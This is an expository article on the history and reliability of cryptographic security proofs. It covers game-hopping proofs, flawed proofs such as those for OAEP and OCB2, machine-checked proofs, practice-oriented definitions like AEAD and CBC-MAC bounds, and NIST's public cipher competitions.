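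Some changes only describe the same game in another way, so they don't affect the adversary's chance of winning. Others replace something in the game with a substitute that the adversary is assumed to be unable to distinguish from the original. For example, truly random bits may replace the output of a pseudorandom generator, and an adversary that noticed the change would break the generator. The remaining changes affect only what happens after some unlikely event, which Bellare and Rogaway call "bad".

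For these they use what they call the fundamental lemma of game-playing. If games G and H run identically until the bad event happens, then for any adversary

|Pr[it wins G] − Pr[it wins H]| ≤ Pr[bad].

This is because, when both games use the same coin tosses, the adversary sees the same things and gets the same result unless the bad event happens. Only runs with the bad event can make the chances of winning differ, so if those runs are 1% of the total, the chances differ by at most 1 percentage point. Shoup calls this fact completely trivial but uses it so often that he names it the Difference Lemma.

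Bellare and Rogaway write each game as a short program that sets a variable called *bad* when the event occurs. A reader can compare two programs line by line and check that they differ only after *bad* is set. Shoup uses ordinary probability theory and considers the choice between the two approaches mostly a matter of taste.

### From a permutation to a function

A block cipher never turns two different blocks into the same one under the same key, because the receiver could not decrypt the result. The ideal block cipher is therefore a random permutation, a random shuffling of all possible blocks. Many proofs are simpler with a random function, whose outputs are independent and may repeat. So authors often begin by replacing the permutation with a function, and they need to know how much the replacement changes the security bound.

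Suppose the adversary may submit q different blocks of n bits to a box and see the outputs. Shoup imagines a gnome inside the box.

1. In the first game, the box contains a random permutation.
2. In the second, the gnome makes up the outputs as he goes. He draws a random block for each query, and if he has used that block before, he replaces it with a random unused one. This produces exactly what a random permutation would, so the adversary's behaviour doesn't change.
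3. In the third, the gnome forgets to check for repeats. The box now contains a random function.

The last two games are identical until a randomly drawn block repeats an earlier one. There are q(q−1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. By the fundamental lemma, an adversary's advantage in telling the two games apart is at most q(q−1)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

With 4-bit blocks and three queries, for example, the limit is 3/16, or 18.8%, and the exact chance of a repeat is 18.0%. For DES, which has 64-bit blocks, the limit reaches about one half after 2³² queries (about 34 gigabytes of data), so a proof that includes this step guarantees almost nothing. For AES, which has 128-bit blocks, the limit after the same number of queries is only about 2⁻⁶⁵.

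Several authors gave faulty proofs of even this short result. They assumed that a random function behaves like a random permutation in runs where no output repeats. Tadayoshi Kohno found a counterexample with one-bit blocks. The adversary submits 0. If it gets 0 back, it outputs "yes" and stops. If it gets 1, it submits 1 and outputs "yes" only if it gets 1 again. With a random permutation, it outputs "yes" half the time. With a random function, a quarter of the runs contain a repeat, and it outputs "yes" in two thirds of the rest. The limit was correct, and the proof with the gnome does not rely on the false assumption.

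### The gap in OAEP

In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way to add the randomness that RSA originally lacked. The sender attaches a row of zeros to the message and picks a random string r. She masks the padded message with a hash of r to get s, then masks r with a hash of s to get t. (Masking one string with another means flipping the bits of the first wherever the second has a 1.) She then applies RSA to s and t together. The receiver undoes these steps and rejects the message if the zeros are missing.

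People believed that Bellare and Rogaway's proof covered chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the adversary can have any ciphertext decrypted except the one it is trying to read, and that it held for every one-to-one trapdoor function, not only RSA. A reduction has to answer the adversary's decryption requests without the secret key. The proof's idea was that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without hashing the right r and s. The reduction receives every value the adversary hashes, so it can look up the message.

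In 2001 Shoup pointed out that the adversary might be able to alter the ciphertext it is trying to read instead of making one from scratch. He imagined a trapdoor function that leaves s readable and lets anyone flip chosen bits of the hidden t. The adversary flips one message bit in s, hashes the old s and the new one, and flips the bits of t where the hashes differ. This leaves r unchanged, although the adversary has never seen it, so the altered ciphertext decrypts to the original message with one bit flipped. The adversary asks for the decryption and flips the bit back to recover the message.

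RSA doesn't leave s readable. At the same conference, Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that OAEP is secure if no adversary can recover s from the ciphertext, and that for RSA, recovering s is as hard as recovering s and t together.

Small numbers can illustrate the second step. Suppose n is 713, and a box reveals all but the last digit of an encrypted number. The box returns 45 for one ciphertext, so the number is between 450 and 459. Anyone can multiply the ciphertext by an encryption of 20 to get an encryption of 20 times the number, and the box returns 56 for this new ciphertext. Multiplying each candidate by 20 and dividing by 713 leaves remainders of 444, 464, 484, and so on up to 624. Only 564 begins with 56, and it comes from 456. Real keys leave far too many possible endings to try each one, but a fast method finds the right one.

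The repaired proof gives a weaker guarantee because the reduction needs the adversary to succeed twice. An adversary that works 1% of the time therefore gives a method for reversing RSA that works about 0.01% of the time. Users were lucky that the scheme was sound, because several standards already included OAEP with RSA by the time of the repair, according to *What is a proof?*, a 2007 post to a cryptography mailing list.

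### Ten flawed proofs

Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable proofs that turned out to contain errors. All ten concerned protocols of practical importance or closely related questions, and by their count, seven had appeared at CRYPTO or Eurocrypt.

| Subject of the proof | Published | Error reported | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP | 1994 | 2001 | 7 | New proof for RSA, weaker bound |
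| A limit on how good proofs for some signatures can be | 2002 | 2012 | 10 | Limit doesn't apply to a common form of RSA |
| Identity-based encryption | 2003 | 2005 | 2 | New proof, weaker bound |
| GCM (authenticated encryption) | 2004 | 2012 | 8 | Repaired, weaker bound |
| HMQV (key agreement) | 2005 | 2007 | 2 | Some versions insecure |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC (message authentication) | 2005 | 2016 | 11 | Repaired, weaker bound for CBC-MAC |
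| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Repaired |
| XLS (encryption of odd-length messages) | 2007 | 2014 | 7 | Insecure, withdrawn |
| XCB (disk encryption) | 2007 | 2015 | 8 | Insecure for some message lengths |
| Building an ideal cipher from a random function | 2008 | 2011 | 3 | New proof for a longer construction |

Koblitz and Menezes date the reporting of the OAEP error to 2002, when the journal version of Shoup's paper came out. If we use 2001 instead, the errors went unreported for an average of 6.1 years, with a median of 7. Three of the schemes were insecure in at least some versions or uses. Most of the other results still hold in a weaker form.

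These figures can't show how often security proofs are wrong, because Koblitz and Menezes chose cases they already knew about and nobody has checked a random sample. Koblitz and Menezes also list flawed proofs for 35 other types of protocol. Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute and his coauthors found errors in proofs for eight types, so the number of known errors probably depends a good deal on how many people look for them.

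Some of the errors are simple once pointed out. One proof concerned a quick way to check many RSA signatures at once. Each signature s should satisfy s³ = h, where h is a hash of its message and all arithmetic is modulo n. The receiver multiplies the signatures together, cubes the product and compares the result with the product of the hashes. The proof assumed that no message appears twice, but the definition allowed repeats. An attacker can add three copies of an unsigned message with hash h′, give each copy the "signature" 1, and multiply one genuine signature by h′. Both sides of the comparison are then multiplied by h′³, so the receiver accepts the unsigned message.

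### OCB2

The longest delay Koblitz and Menezes mention involves a scheme outside their list of ten. Rogaway published OCB2, a fast method of authenticated encryption, in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who obtained the encryption of one suitable two-block message could forge another encrypted message. Others soon extended the attack to read messages.

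OCB2 processes blocks with a component that has its own security proof. That proof holds only if the scheme using the component follows certain rules, and OCB2 sometimes breaks them when it decrypts a tampered message. The theorem about the component was correct, but the proof for OCB2 applied it where its conditions did not hold. Rogaway's earlier and later versions, OCB1 and OCB3, do not have this problem.

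For fourteen years, nobody reported the error in the proof, even though one of the field's leading authors wrote it and the scheme was an international standard for nine of those years. The attack was short and needed no new mathematics.

### Errors in the framework's own example

Bellare and Rogaway also used their game framework, in the paper that set it out, to answer an old question about triple encryption. Banks and others had strengthened DES by applying it three times with different keys. Applying it twice hardly helps, because an attacker who knows one message and its ciphertext can encrypt the message under every possible first key, decrypt the ciphertext under every possible second key, and look for a match between the results.

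Bellare and Rogaway treated DES as an ideal cipher, with an independent random permutation for each key. In this model, an adversary needs about 2⁵⁵ queries to gain an advantage of one half against single encryption and about 2⁵⁵·⁵ against double encryption. They announced a proof that triple encryption raises the number to at least 2⁷⁸·⁵.

In 2009, Gaži and Maurer reported in *Cascade Encryption Revisited* that Bellare and Rogaway's proof about triple encryption contained errors. The proof had to bound the chance that an adversary follows a block through all three keys, because an adversary who does this can recognise triple encryption at once. Bellare and Rogaway counted only the paths that use the keys in the order 1, 2, 3, but an adversary can also start partway through and use them in the order 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2. They also calculated the probability of one kind of path but later needed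 the probability of a different kind.

Bellare and Rogaway corrected the first error in a new version. But Gaži and Maurer showed, with an adversary a few lines long, that the second error remained in another form. They repaired the whole proof, confirmed the figure of about 2⁷⁸, and extended the result to five encryptions, which are secure up to about 2⁸³ queries. Mennink and Preneel later claimed in *Triple and Quadruple Encryption* (2014) to have found the exact security level of triple DES.

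Game hopping did not prevent these errors, but it may have made them easier to find. Gaži and Maurer could identify the two games that the proof treated as nearly indistinguishable and describe an adversary that told them apart.

### Why did errors last so long?

Bellare and Rogaway had warned in the same paper that many proofs were becoming impossible to verify and that their field "may be approaching a crisis of rigor." Shai Halevi of IBM thought the reasons were partly social, since cryptographers publish mostly at conferences instead of in journals.

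Koblitz and Menezes develop this explanation. Conferences have fixed deadlines, so authors write and referees read in a hurry. Researchers need many publications to get jobs for themselves and their students, and they gain nothing by spending a week checking a proof in someone else's appendix. Cryptanalysts have an incentive to look for attacks on a scheme, but finding a gap in a proof brings much less fame unless it leads to an attack.

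The number of papers also grew. In 2002 authors posted fewer than four a week to the IACR's preprint archive. They posted 1,251 in 2018, or 24 a week, and by 2024 they were posting more than 2,000 a year, or about 40 a week. Some of this growth comes from new researchers, who can also act as referees, and some from the archive's popularity. But Koblitz and Menezes saw no notable improvement in checking after the early 2000s.

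After Shoup's discovery, Stern, Pointcheval and two colleagues wrote that people had overlooked how much time proofs need for public discussion. Cryptographers already allowed that time for ciphers but had been slower to allow it for proofs, perhaps because a published theorem looks finished.

### What is a security proof worth?

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) argued more broadly that the mathematicians' habit of stating theorems and proving them has limited relevance to cryptography and often produces confusing papers. They prefer the word "argument" to "proof" because, they say, outsiders accept a proof without reading it but feel entitled to question an argument.

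Bluetooth, which connects headphones and other devices by radio, supports their point. When two devices pair, each sends the other the two coordinates of a point on an elliptic curve. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner checks that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this was secure. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices could replace the second coordinate of both points with zero. The numbers still matched because they depended only on the first coordinates. A quarter of the time, both devices ended up with the key 0, which the attacker also knew. Lindell's proof was about a slightly different protocol, which treated each point as a single object and calculated the six digits from both coordinates.

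Another dispute concerned how to read a theorem. In 2006 Bellare published a proof about HMAC, a widely used way to make authentication tags from a hash function. He concluded that HMAC with the hash function MD5 was safe for up to about 2⁴⁴ queries. Koblitz and Menezes calculated that his theorem guaranteed at most 2²². His reduction used a pair of messages that certainly exists but that nobody knows how to find. The theorem therefore assumes that the hash function resists even attackers who are given such information, and these attackers can do much better than guess keys. Bellare replied that people had always understood explicit numerical bounds in this way. A practitioner would have had trouble choosing between the two figures.

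Goldreich replied to the 2004 paper in his essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim, and accused Koblitz and Menezes of misunderstanding a quarter of a century of theoretical research. Jonathan Katz, who wrote a leading textbook with Lindell, also defended proofs. He called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject them because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics.

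By 2019 Koblitz and Menezes were quoting Katz's remark with approval. They accepted that proofs make authors be precise and rule out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. An obstacle in a proof can also reveal a weakness in the scheme. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much confidence a proof should give to someone who hasn't checked it. The critics have the better evidence on this, because the known errors lasted so long. But the same cases also support Goldreich and Katz. Shoup could show that the claim about OAEP was false because it specified exactly which functions and adversaries it covered. He could not have refuted an informal claim that OAEP was hard to break until somebody broke it.

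### Proofs that a computer checks

Halevi proposed a program to help people write and verify game-hopping proofs. Bellare and Rogaway agreed, and said this was one reason they had written games as programs.

Blanchet and Pointcheval presented such a tool in *Automated Security Proofs with Sequences of Games* in 2006. Blanchet's program, CryptoVerif, looks for a sequence of games by itself, sometimes with hints from the user. One of its first results was a proof for a simple signature scheme that Bellare and Rogaway had already analysed by hand. Koblitz thought this proof, which took a program with 14,800 lines of code, only formalised an intuitive argument and left out the interaction between adversary and signer.

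With EasyCrypt, which appeared a few years later, a person writes the games and the reasons for each step, and the computer checks every step, including those a human reviewer might skip in an appendix. This takes much more work than a proof on paper. Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a machine-checked proof for OAEP in 2011, and several groups have checked the switch from a permutation to a function.

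Machine checking has also uncovered new errors. In 2023 a group trying to formalise a proof for Dilithium, a signature scheme that NIST had selected as a standard in 2022, found a gap shared by several published proofs. They repaired it and checked the main part of the new proof in EasyCrypt. In 2024 another group did similar work for Kyber, NIST's new standard for agreeing on keys.

Lean, a proof checker popular with mathematicians, has a shorter record in cryptography. In 2024 Devon Tuma and Nicholas Hopper used it to verify a standard way of turning identification protocols into signatures. Lean checks proofs by AI systems the same way it checks proofs by people, so a long proof need not wait for a referee willing to read it. Someone still has to read the definition and check that the formal description of the scheme matches the real scheme.

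Researchers analysed version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, with CryptoVerif, with a second automatic tool and by hand. In March 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron still found an attack on devices that already share a key and can each start or answer a conversation. The attacker sends a device's own messages back to it, a trick that Bellare and Rogaway's definition for login protocols had covered since the 1990s. They traced the oversight to gaps in the manual analysis and in the analysis with the second tool, and warned that automatic proofs can be wrong or incomplete if the model leaves out an assumption.

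## How did deployed systems change the definitions?

Bellare and Rogaway wrote their definition for login protocols at IBM, which they joined in the early 1990s. Rogaway had expected to spend two or three years teaching the new science to engineers who knew no cryptography, a plan he now calls as naive as it was arrogant. The engineers were ahead of him in many ways, working on problems that he had never heard of and that the theory of the time couldn't handle.

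### Two hats

Rogaway's colleagues at IBM dealt with this by taking what he and Bellare called the two-hat approach. A researcher wore a theory hat to write papers for theory and cryptography conferences, and a practice hat to design or attack real systems by intuition. Rogaway and Bellare disliked this approach because anyone who put on the practice hat had to give up what they knew from theory and, worse, the habit of defining a problem before trying to solve it.

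The theory was hard to use as it stood. Engineers mostly built their systems from block ciphers such as DES, and theorists had proved almost nothing about such systems, as Bellare (1999) explains in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*. The schemes with proofs were usually far too slow. Engineers also had to choose a key length, which they couldn't get from a proof about polynomial time and negligible probabilities.

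Theorists and system designers sometimes worked in opposite directions. Theorists showed how to build a secure block cipher from any one-way function, though the construction was long and slow. The designers of the Unix operating system needed a one-way function for storing passwords, so that a thief who copied the password file couldn't recover the passwords. They already had a block cipher, so they built the one-way function from it.

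Bellare and Rogaway took their problems from engineers and built on the ciphers that engineers already used, but they kept the definitions and reductions of theoretical cryptography. They called this approach practice-oriented provable security.

### What was Kerberos supposed to achieve?

Kerberos relies on a central server that shares a long-lived key with every user. When two users want to talk, the server gives them a temporary "session key". Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had proposed protocols of this kind in 1978 and warned that they were prone to extremely subtle errors. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco then found one in Needham and Schroeder's own design. An attacker who got hold of an old session key could trick a user into accepting it again.

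Dozens of protocols followed, and many had similar problems. Bellare and Rogaway's *Provably Secure Session Key Distribution* describes how designers would propose a protocol, then repeatedly break and repair it. Nobody could tell when the repairs were finished, because nobody had stated what the protocol should achieve. Other researchers used special logics to check a protocol's reasoning, and they uncovered errors this way. But these logics treated encryption as perfect, so a protocol could pass and still be insecure with a real cipher.

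Kerberos was too complicated to be a starting point. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution*, considered two parties, Alice and Bob, who already share a long-lived key. In their model, an adversary controls the network, so Alice and Bob exchange messages only with the adversary. This makes it hard to define what it means for Alice to have talked to Bob.

Their solution was to compare the two sides' records. If the adversary passes every message on unchanged and in order, it has done no more harm than a wire, and the two conversations "match". A protocol is secure if Alice and Bob accept whenever their conversations match, and if the adversary has only a negligible chance of getting either of them to accept when they don't. Bellare and Rogaway proved that this short protocol meets the definition:

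1. Alice sends Bob a random number, say 58.
2. Bob picks a random number of his own, say 31. He sends it with a tag that he computes from the shared key and the text "Bob, Alice, 58, 31".
3. Alice checks the tag and replies with a tag for "Alice, 31", which Bob checks.

Sending Bob's tags back to him no longer works, because they name him as the sender. The numbers must also be unpredictable. If Alice used a counter, an attacker could guess that her next number would be 59 and get Bob's reply to 59 in advance. The attacker could then send Alice that reply after Bob had switched off his computer. Alice would accept, but the conversations wouldn't match, because Bob would have replied before she sent her number.

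Bellare and Rogaway added the Reveal and Test queries to cover session keys. The adversary can use Reveal to get the keys of some conversations, and in Test it must distinguish the key of another conversation from a random key. Reveal represents the kind of key leak that Denning and Sacco had exploited.

Bellare and Rogaway added the Corrupt query later, in their paper on session keys, which returned to the three-party problem behind Kerberos. The query gives the adversary everything one user knows and lets it replace that user's long-lived key. Bellare and Rogaway knew of no earlier three-party protocol that met the new definition. Their own protocol was simpler than its predecessors, which they thought often had irrelevant features.

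The new definition mistakenly required the adversary to make its Test query last. Charles Rackoff soon gave an example of a protocol that met the definition but wasn't safe for some applications that used the key. A real attacker can watch a key in use and go on interfering with other conversations. Rogaway says that letting the adversary make more queries after Test solved the problem.

Rogaway also came to doubt the main goal of the 1993 paper, which was to let each party confirm the other's identity. Learning that Bob was there a moment ago does Alice little good, since he may have left, but a shared key protects whatever they say next. The 1993 definition was precise and the protocol met it, but for most applications confirming identity was less useful than sharing a key. Rogaway still recommends working on problems that practitioners have and theorists haven't looked at, because practitioners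 won't waste their time on a pointless one.

### A proof with numbers in it

Banks and other users had long protected messages with CBC-MAC, a method for computing tags with a block cipher. The sender encrypts the first block of the message, combines the result with the second block, encrypts again, and continues to the end. The last result is the tag. CBC-MAC was already a US and international standard when Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway gave the first proof of its security in 1994, published in full as *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code* (2000).

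At first, they thought such a proof was impossible, because the asymptotic definitions don't apply to a cipher with a fixed key length. Then they realised that they didn't need to decide which adversaries count as efficient. They could give each adversary a number, called its advantage, and state how that number depends on the adversary's computing time and how much data the adversary sees. This approach, known as concrete security, let users decide what level of risk was acceptable.

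For CBC-MAC, suppose an adversary sees the tags of q messages, each made of m blocks of n bits, and then tries to forge a tag for another message of the same length. By their reduction,

chance of forgery ≤ advantage against the cipher + 2m²q²/2ⁿ.

The first term accounts for an adversary with similar computing time that tries to distinguish the cipher from a random permutation. The second accounts for chance collisions between blocks, as in the switch from a permutation to a function.

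Rogaway's figure of 2⁻⁵⁵ for a billion one-kilobyte messages under AES comes from the second term. AES has 128-bit blocks, so a kilobyte fills 64, or 2⁶, of them, and a billion messages is about 2³⁰. The term is therefore 2 × 2¹² × 2⁶⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion.

DES blocks are half as long, so each message fills 128 of them and the second term comes to 2,048. Since no probability can exceed 1, the theorem then guarantees nothing. To keep this term below one in a million, a bank would have to change its DES key after about 23,000 such messages, a figure that an asymptotic proof couldn't have provided.

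Bart Preneel and Paul van Oorschot's attack on CBC-MAC works after about 2ⁿᐟ² messages, or four billion for DES. Bellare points out that, roughly speaking, the proof rules out attacks with fewer messages, so the attack and the proof together show how secure the method is. He also gives a commercial reason for improving a reduction. If the reduction loses a lot of security, users need longer keys to compensate, which slows the system down.

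The proof also requires all messages to have the same length, a condition that users could easily overlook. In a toy version, each block is a single digit, and the sender adds each new digit to the cipher's previous output, drops any tens, and enciphers the result. Suppose the message 3 has the tag 8. Then the message 35 also has the tag 8, because the cipher turns 3 into 8, 8 + 5 leaves 3, and the cipher turns that 3 into 8. An attacker who has seen only the tag for 3 can therefore forge the tag for 35.

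### Encryption that people misused

In 1997 Bellare, Rogaway and two colleagues adapted Goldwasser and Micali's definition to encryption with a shared key. In their definition, an adversary submits messages to a box that encrypts either the messages themselves or strings of zeros of the same length. A scheme is good if no adversary with reasonable resources can tell which the box is encrypting.

Some schemes that meet this definition let an attacker change messages at will. Suppose the sender encrypts a payment of 100 by adding the secret digits 472, again dropping tens, and sends 572. (In practice, a block cipher would produce fresh secret digits for every message.) An attacker who knows only that the first digit of the payment is 1 can change the ciphertext to 372 by adding 8 to its first digit. The receiver subtracts 472 and gets 900. The attacker has learned nothing new about the message,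 so the attack doesn't count as a win under the 1997 definition.

Bellare and Rogaway knew that their definition covered only privacy. Rogaway recalls that if somebody had shown him an encryption scheme that also detected tampering, he might have advised them not to call it encryption. But users, including the designers of Kerberos, commonly assumed that decryption would reject an altered message. Rogaway concludes from experience that users will misuse any tool that does less than they expect.

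Users had two other problems. Computers along a network route must read a message's headers, so the sender can't encrypt them, but the receiver still needs to know that nobody has altered them. The 1997 schemes also needed fresh random bits, and programmers often failed to supply good ones. Some followed mistaken advice that a counter would do.

Between 2000 and 2006, Rogaway and others worked out a definition that covers all of this, called authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD). The encryption procedure takes a key, a message, a header and a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. The number can be a counter. Decryption returns either the message or an error.

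In the game, the adversary gets one of two pairs of boxes. The real pair encrypts and decrypts under a random key. In the fake pair, the encryption box returns random bits of the right length and the decryption box rejects everything. The adversary may not repeat a number when encrypting, and it may not submit a ciphertext from the encryption box for decryption with the same number and header. It wins if it can tell which pair it has. An adversary that uses the attack on the payment now wins almost every time, because the real decryption box returns 900 when the fake one would reject the ciphertext.

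The theorems proved under the 1997 definition remained true, but cryptographers moved to AEAD because people kept using encryption for a purpose that the older definition didn't cover. Rogaway regards this as evidence that cryptographers construct their field rather than discover it, and contrasts his view with Goldreich's claim that cryptography is a science. How people used encryption influenced which definition was worth having, but not which schemes met it. Soon after the first definitions of authenticated encryption appeared, the NSA proposed a fast scheme called dual counter mode. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and so did another group. He thinks the flaw was fairly obvious to anyone who understood the definition, though he was one of the few specialists in such schemes.

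### Bleichenbacher's attack on SSL

Theorists had the stronger definition for public-key encryption before users knew they needed it. Rackoff and Daniel Simon defined security against chosen-ciphertext attacks in 1991. Their definition assumes an adversary that can have almost anything decrypted, which could easily seem unrealistic to a practitioner, since no sensible company would offer such a service.

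In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs showed that web servers were accidentally revealing partial information about the decryptions of ciphertexts sent to them. In SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections, the browser chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's RSA key. The PKCS#1 format required the padded secret to begin with certain fixed digits. Many servers returned an error message when a decrypted ciphertext did not begin with those digits.

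For example, suppose n is 713 and the server accepts only numbers from 200 to 299. An attacker has recorded a ciphertext that encrypts 230, but he knows only that the number is in the accepted range. He multiplies the ciphertext by an encryption of 4. The result decrypts to the remainder when 4 × 230 = 920 is divided by 713, which is 207, so the server accepts it. Only the numbers from 229 to 253 give an accepted result when multiplied by 4, so one query has reduced the possibilities from 100 to 25. Bleichenbacher needed about a million queries for a real key, and a busy server might well process that many.

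RSA's company revised PKCS#1 and adopted OAEP, Bellare and Rogaway's padding method. Bellare says it did so because OAEP came with a proof of resistance to chosen-ciphertext attacks and was just as practical as the old format. He and Rogaway hadn't thought of Bleichenbacher's attack when they designed OAEP. They didn't have to, because an adversary that can ask for whole decryptions can also find out whether a decryption begins with the right digits. (Shoup had not yet found the gap in the proof, and the later repair covers RSA.)

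Many websites took much longer to change. Later versions of SSL, renamed TLS, kept the old format, with instructions for servers to hide the error. In 2017 researchers found that variants of Bleichenbacher's attack still worked on several large sites, including Facebook.

### Analysis before release

The security engineer Paul Kocher (2015) described a "chasm between research and application" in slides that date from the early 2000s. Few engineers understood cryptography, few researchers understood engineering, and data about failures was hard to get. For SSL and TLS, the routine was to release a version, wait for researchers to break it, and patch it.

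The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, changed the order for version 1.3, and researchers analysed several drafts before the standard was final. The first draft appeared in 2014 and the final standard in August 2018, after 28 drafts. Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee designed a key exchange with a proof, and the task force's TLS working group used many of their ideas. The group also held a workshop with researchers in February 2016, called "TLS Ready or Not". Cas Cremers and colleagues studied the tenth draft with a proposed extension for identifying clients, and found that an attacker could take a client's signature from one conversation and use it to impersonate the client in another. The working group could fix this before anyone had installed the protocol.

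TLS 1.3 drops the RSA method that Bleichenbacher attacked and allows only authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD) for protecting data. Early analysis missed the attack that Drucker and Gueron published in 2019, but earlier versions of TLS had needed many more repairs after release.

The Real World Crypto meeting grew out of a 2012 workshop in Cambridge on whether cryptographic theory was practically relevant, and it brought many of the same people together every year. Speakers propose talks and don't have to write papers, so an engineer can describe a failure that no research conference would publish. This helps with Kocher's complaint about data. It is hard to tell how much the meeting itself changed any definition, because so many attendees were already working on TLS.

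Telegram is a messaging service that reportedly had 950 million monthly users in July 2024. Its designers created their own protocol for connecting users to its servers, without planning for security analysis. *Analysis of the Telegram Key Exchange* (Albrecht, Mareková and colleagues, 2025) gave the first comprehensive security proof for the part of the protocol that agrees on keys. The proof uses a descendant of Bellare and Rogaway's 1993 model, with the same kinds of queries.

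Telegram's protocol had no complete specification, so researchers worked it out from the source code of Telegram's apps and the behavior of its servers. They proved that attackers can't tell its session keys from random ones, but only under several new, unstudied assumptions. One is that the output of the block cipher inside SHA-1, an old hash function, looks random even to an attacker who knows part of the key. If cryptanalysts refute such an assumption, the proof will fail, though Telegram may still be secure.

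Albrecht and colleagues also found that Telegram's servers didn't check whether certain timestamps were recent, which made an attack possible in theory. Telegram fixed this after the researchers reported it. Much of their difficulty arose because the protocol uses the same keys in several algorithms, so they couldn't analyse each algorithm by itself. They advise designers to keep such components separate from the start.

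## What did public competitions add?

Bellare and Rogaway usually assume in their proofs that the underlying block cipher is secure. Since 2001 that cipher has usually been AES, which nobody has proved secure. People trust it largely because NIST chose it through a public competition in which rival designers spent almost two years attacking one another's ciphers.

### The DES call

The government had chosen DES much less openly. The National Bureau of Standards asked the public for encryption algorithms in May 1973, and again in August 1974 after the first call produced nothing suitable. It wanted a high level of security that didn't depend on keeping the algorithm secret, but it did not define security, and nobody at the time could have.

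According to an internal NSA history, the agency started designing a cipher. It then learned that Walter Tuchman's team at IBM was adapting an existing one, so it gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work with the agency on that adaptation. Outsiders could comment on the finished design, but they never saw the NSA's evaluation.

By 1997 DES was becoming insecure. That year volunteers used thousands of computers to find a DES key in 96 days. The Clipper chip had also shown that people would not accept a cipher that the government had designed and evaluated by itself. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) describes the public competition NIST held instead. Smid ran the project, so he is not a neutral judge of its success, but he is frank about his team's worries. NIST had few cryptographers and no money to pay outside ones, so it could offer designers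 only the honour of winning, and everyone else only good material for research papers.

### How NIST chose AES

1. In January 1997 NIST published draft requirements and asked for comments.
2. In April, 73 people discussed the draft at a workshop. They wanted keys of 128 and 256 bits to be mandatory, which spared NIST another argument about whether it had picked a short key on purpose.
3. In September NIST issued the formal call. Entrants had to send a complete specification, source code and an analysis of known attacks, and the winner had to be free for anyone to use.
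4. NIST received 21 packages by the deadline in June 1998 and published the 15 complete ones. The designers presented them that August, and members of the audience proposed attacks on the spot.
5. By March 1999 people had claimed attacks on five of the ciphers. NIST cut the field to five finalists that summer.
6. The finalists went through a second round of analysis, with a conference in April 2000 and a deadline for comments in May.
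7. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It published a draft standard for comment in February 2001 and the final one that November.

Few academics came to the first workshop, because their travel budgets didn't normally cover government meetings. NIST held the three later conferences right before or after a cryptography conference such as CRYPTO, and about 200 people came to each.

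At the second conference, NIST asked the audience which ciphers should advance. Rijndael got 77 votes in favour and 1 against, while LOKI97 got 1 in favour and 86 against. NIST treated the vote as unofficial, but its five finalists were the audience's top five. At the last conference, panellists representing the five finalists had to name the best cipher other than their own. Rijmen, representing Rijndael, chose RC6. The other four chose Rijndael, provided that it repeated its basic step at least 18 times. NIST kept the number at 10 to 14, depending on the key length.

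### Five competitions

NIST used much the same procedure to choose a hash function (SHA-3), ciphers for small devices (lightweight cryptography) and public-key schemes that should resist quantum computers. Daniel Bernstein organised CAESAR, a competition for authenticated encryption, with a committee of academic and industrial cryptographers rather than through a standards body.

| Competition | Call to selection | Entries | Finalists | Broken or withdrawn | Selected |
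|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997–2000 | 21 (15 complete) | 5 | Claimed attacks on 5 in round one | Rijndael |
| SHA-3 | 2007–2012 | 64 (51 accepted) | 5 | About 10 withdrawn in round one | Keccak |
| CAESAR | 2013–2019 | 57 | 7 | At least 9 withdrawn | Ascon, ACORN, AEGIS-128, OCB, Deoxys-II, COLM |
| Lightweight cryptography | 2018–2023 | 57 (56 accepted) | 10 | Several dropped after attacks in round one | Ascon |
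| Post-quantum cryptography | 2016–2025 | 82 (69 accepted) | 7, plus 8 alternates | 5 withdrawn in round one; Rainbow and SIKE broken in 2022 | Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon, SPHINCS+ (2022); HQC (2025) |

The figures for broken entries are not strictly comparable, because some attacks recovered keys on a laptop while others were only slightly faster than trying every key.

In August 2024 NIST published standards based on Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+, named ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The standard based on Falcon was still a draft in August 2026, according to Encryption Consulting (2026). In March 2025 NIST picked HQC, which relies on a different kind of mathematics from Kyber, as Kyber's backup, and planned to finish the HQC standard in 2027.

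### A definition in a call

A standards body that asks for entries has to say what counts as breaking one. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, the security section of its post-quantum call, does this with definitions from the research literature.

For encryption, NIST wanted semantic security against an adversary that can have other ciphertexts decrypted, a property it said was "generally denoted IND-CCA2 security in academic literature." Most entrants offered a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM), which sends a fresh random key instead of a message the sender chooses. In the security game for a KEM, the adversary gets a ciphertext together with either the key inside it or an unrelated random key, and must determine which key it received. It can request decryptions of any other ciphertexts before and after it sees this one.

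For signatures, NIST asked for "existentially unforgeable digital signatures with respect to an adaptive chosen message attack." This is Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest's definition from 1984.

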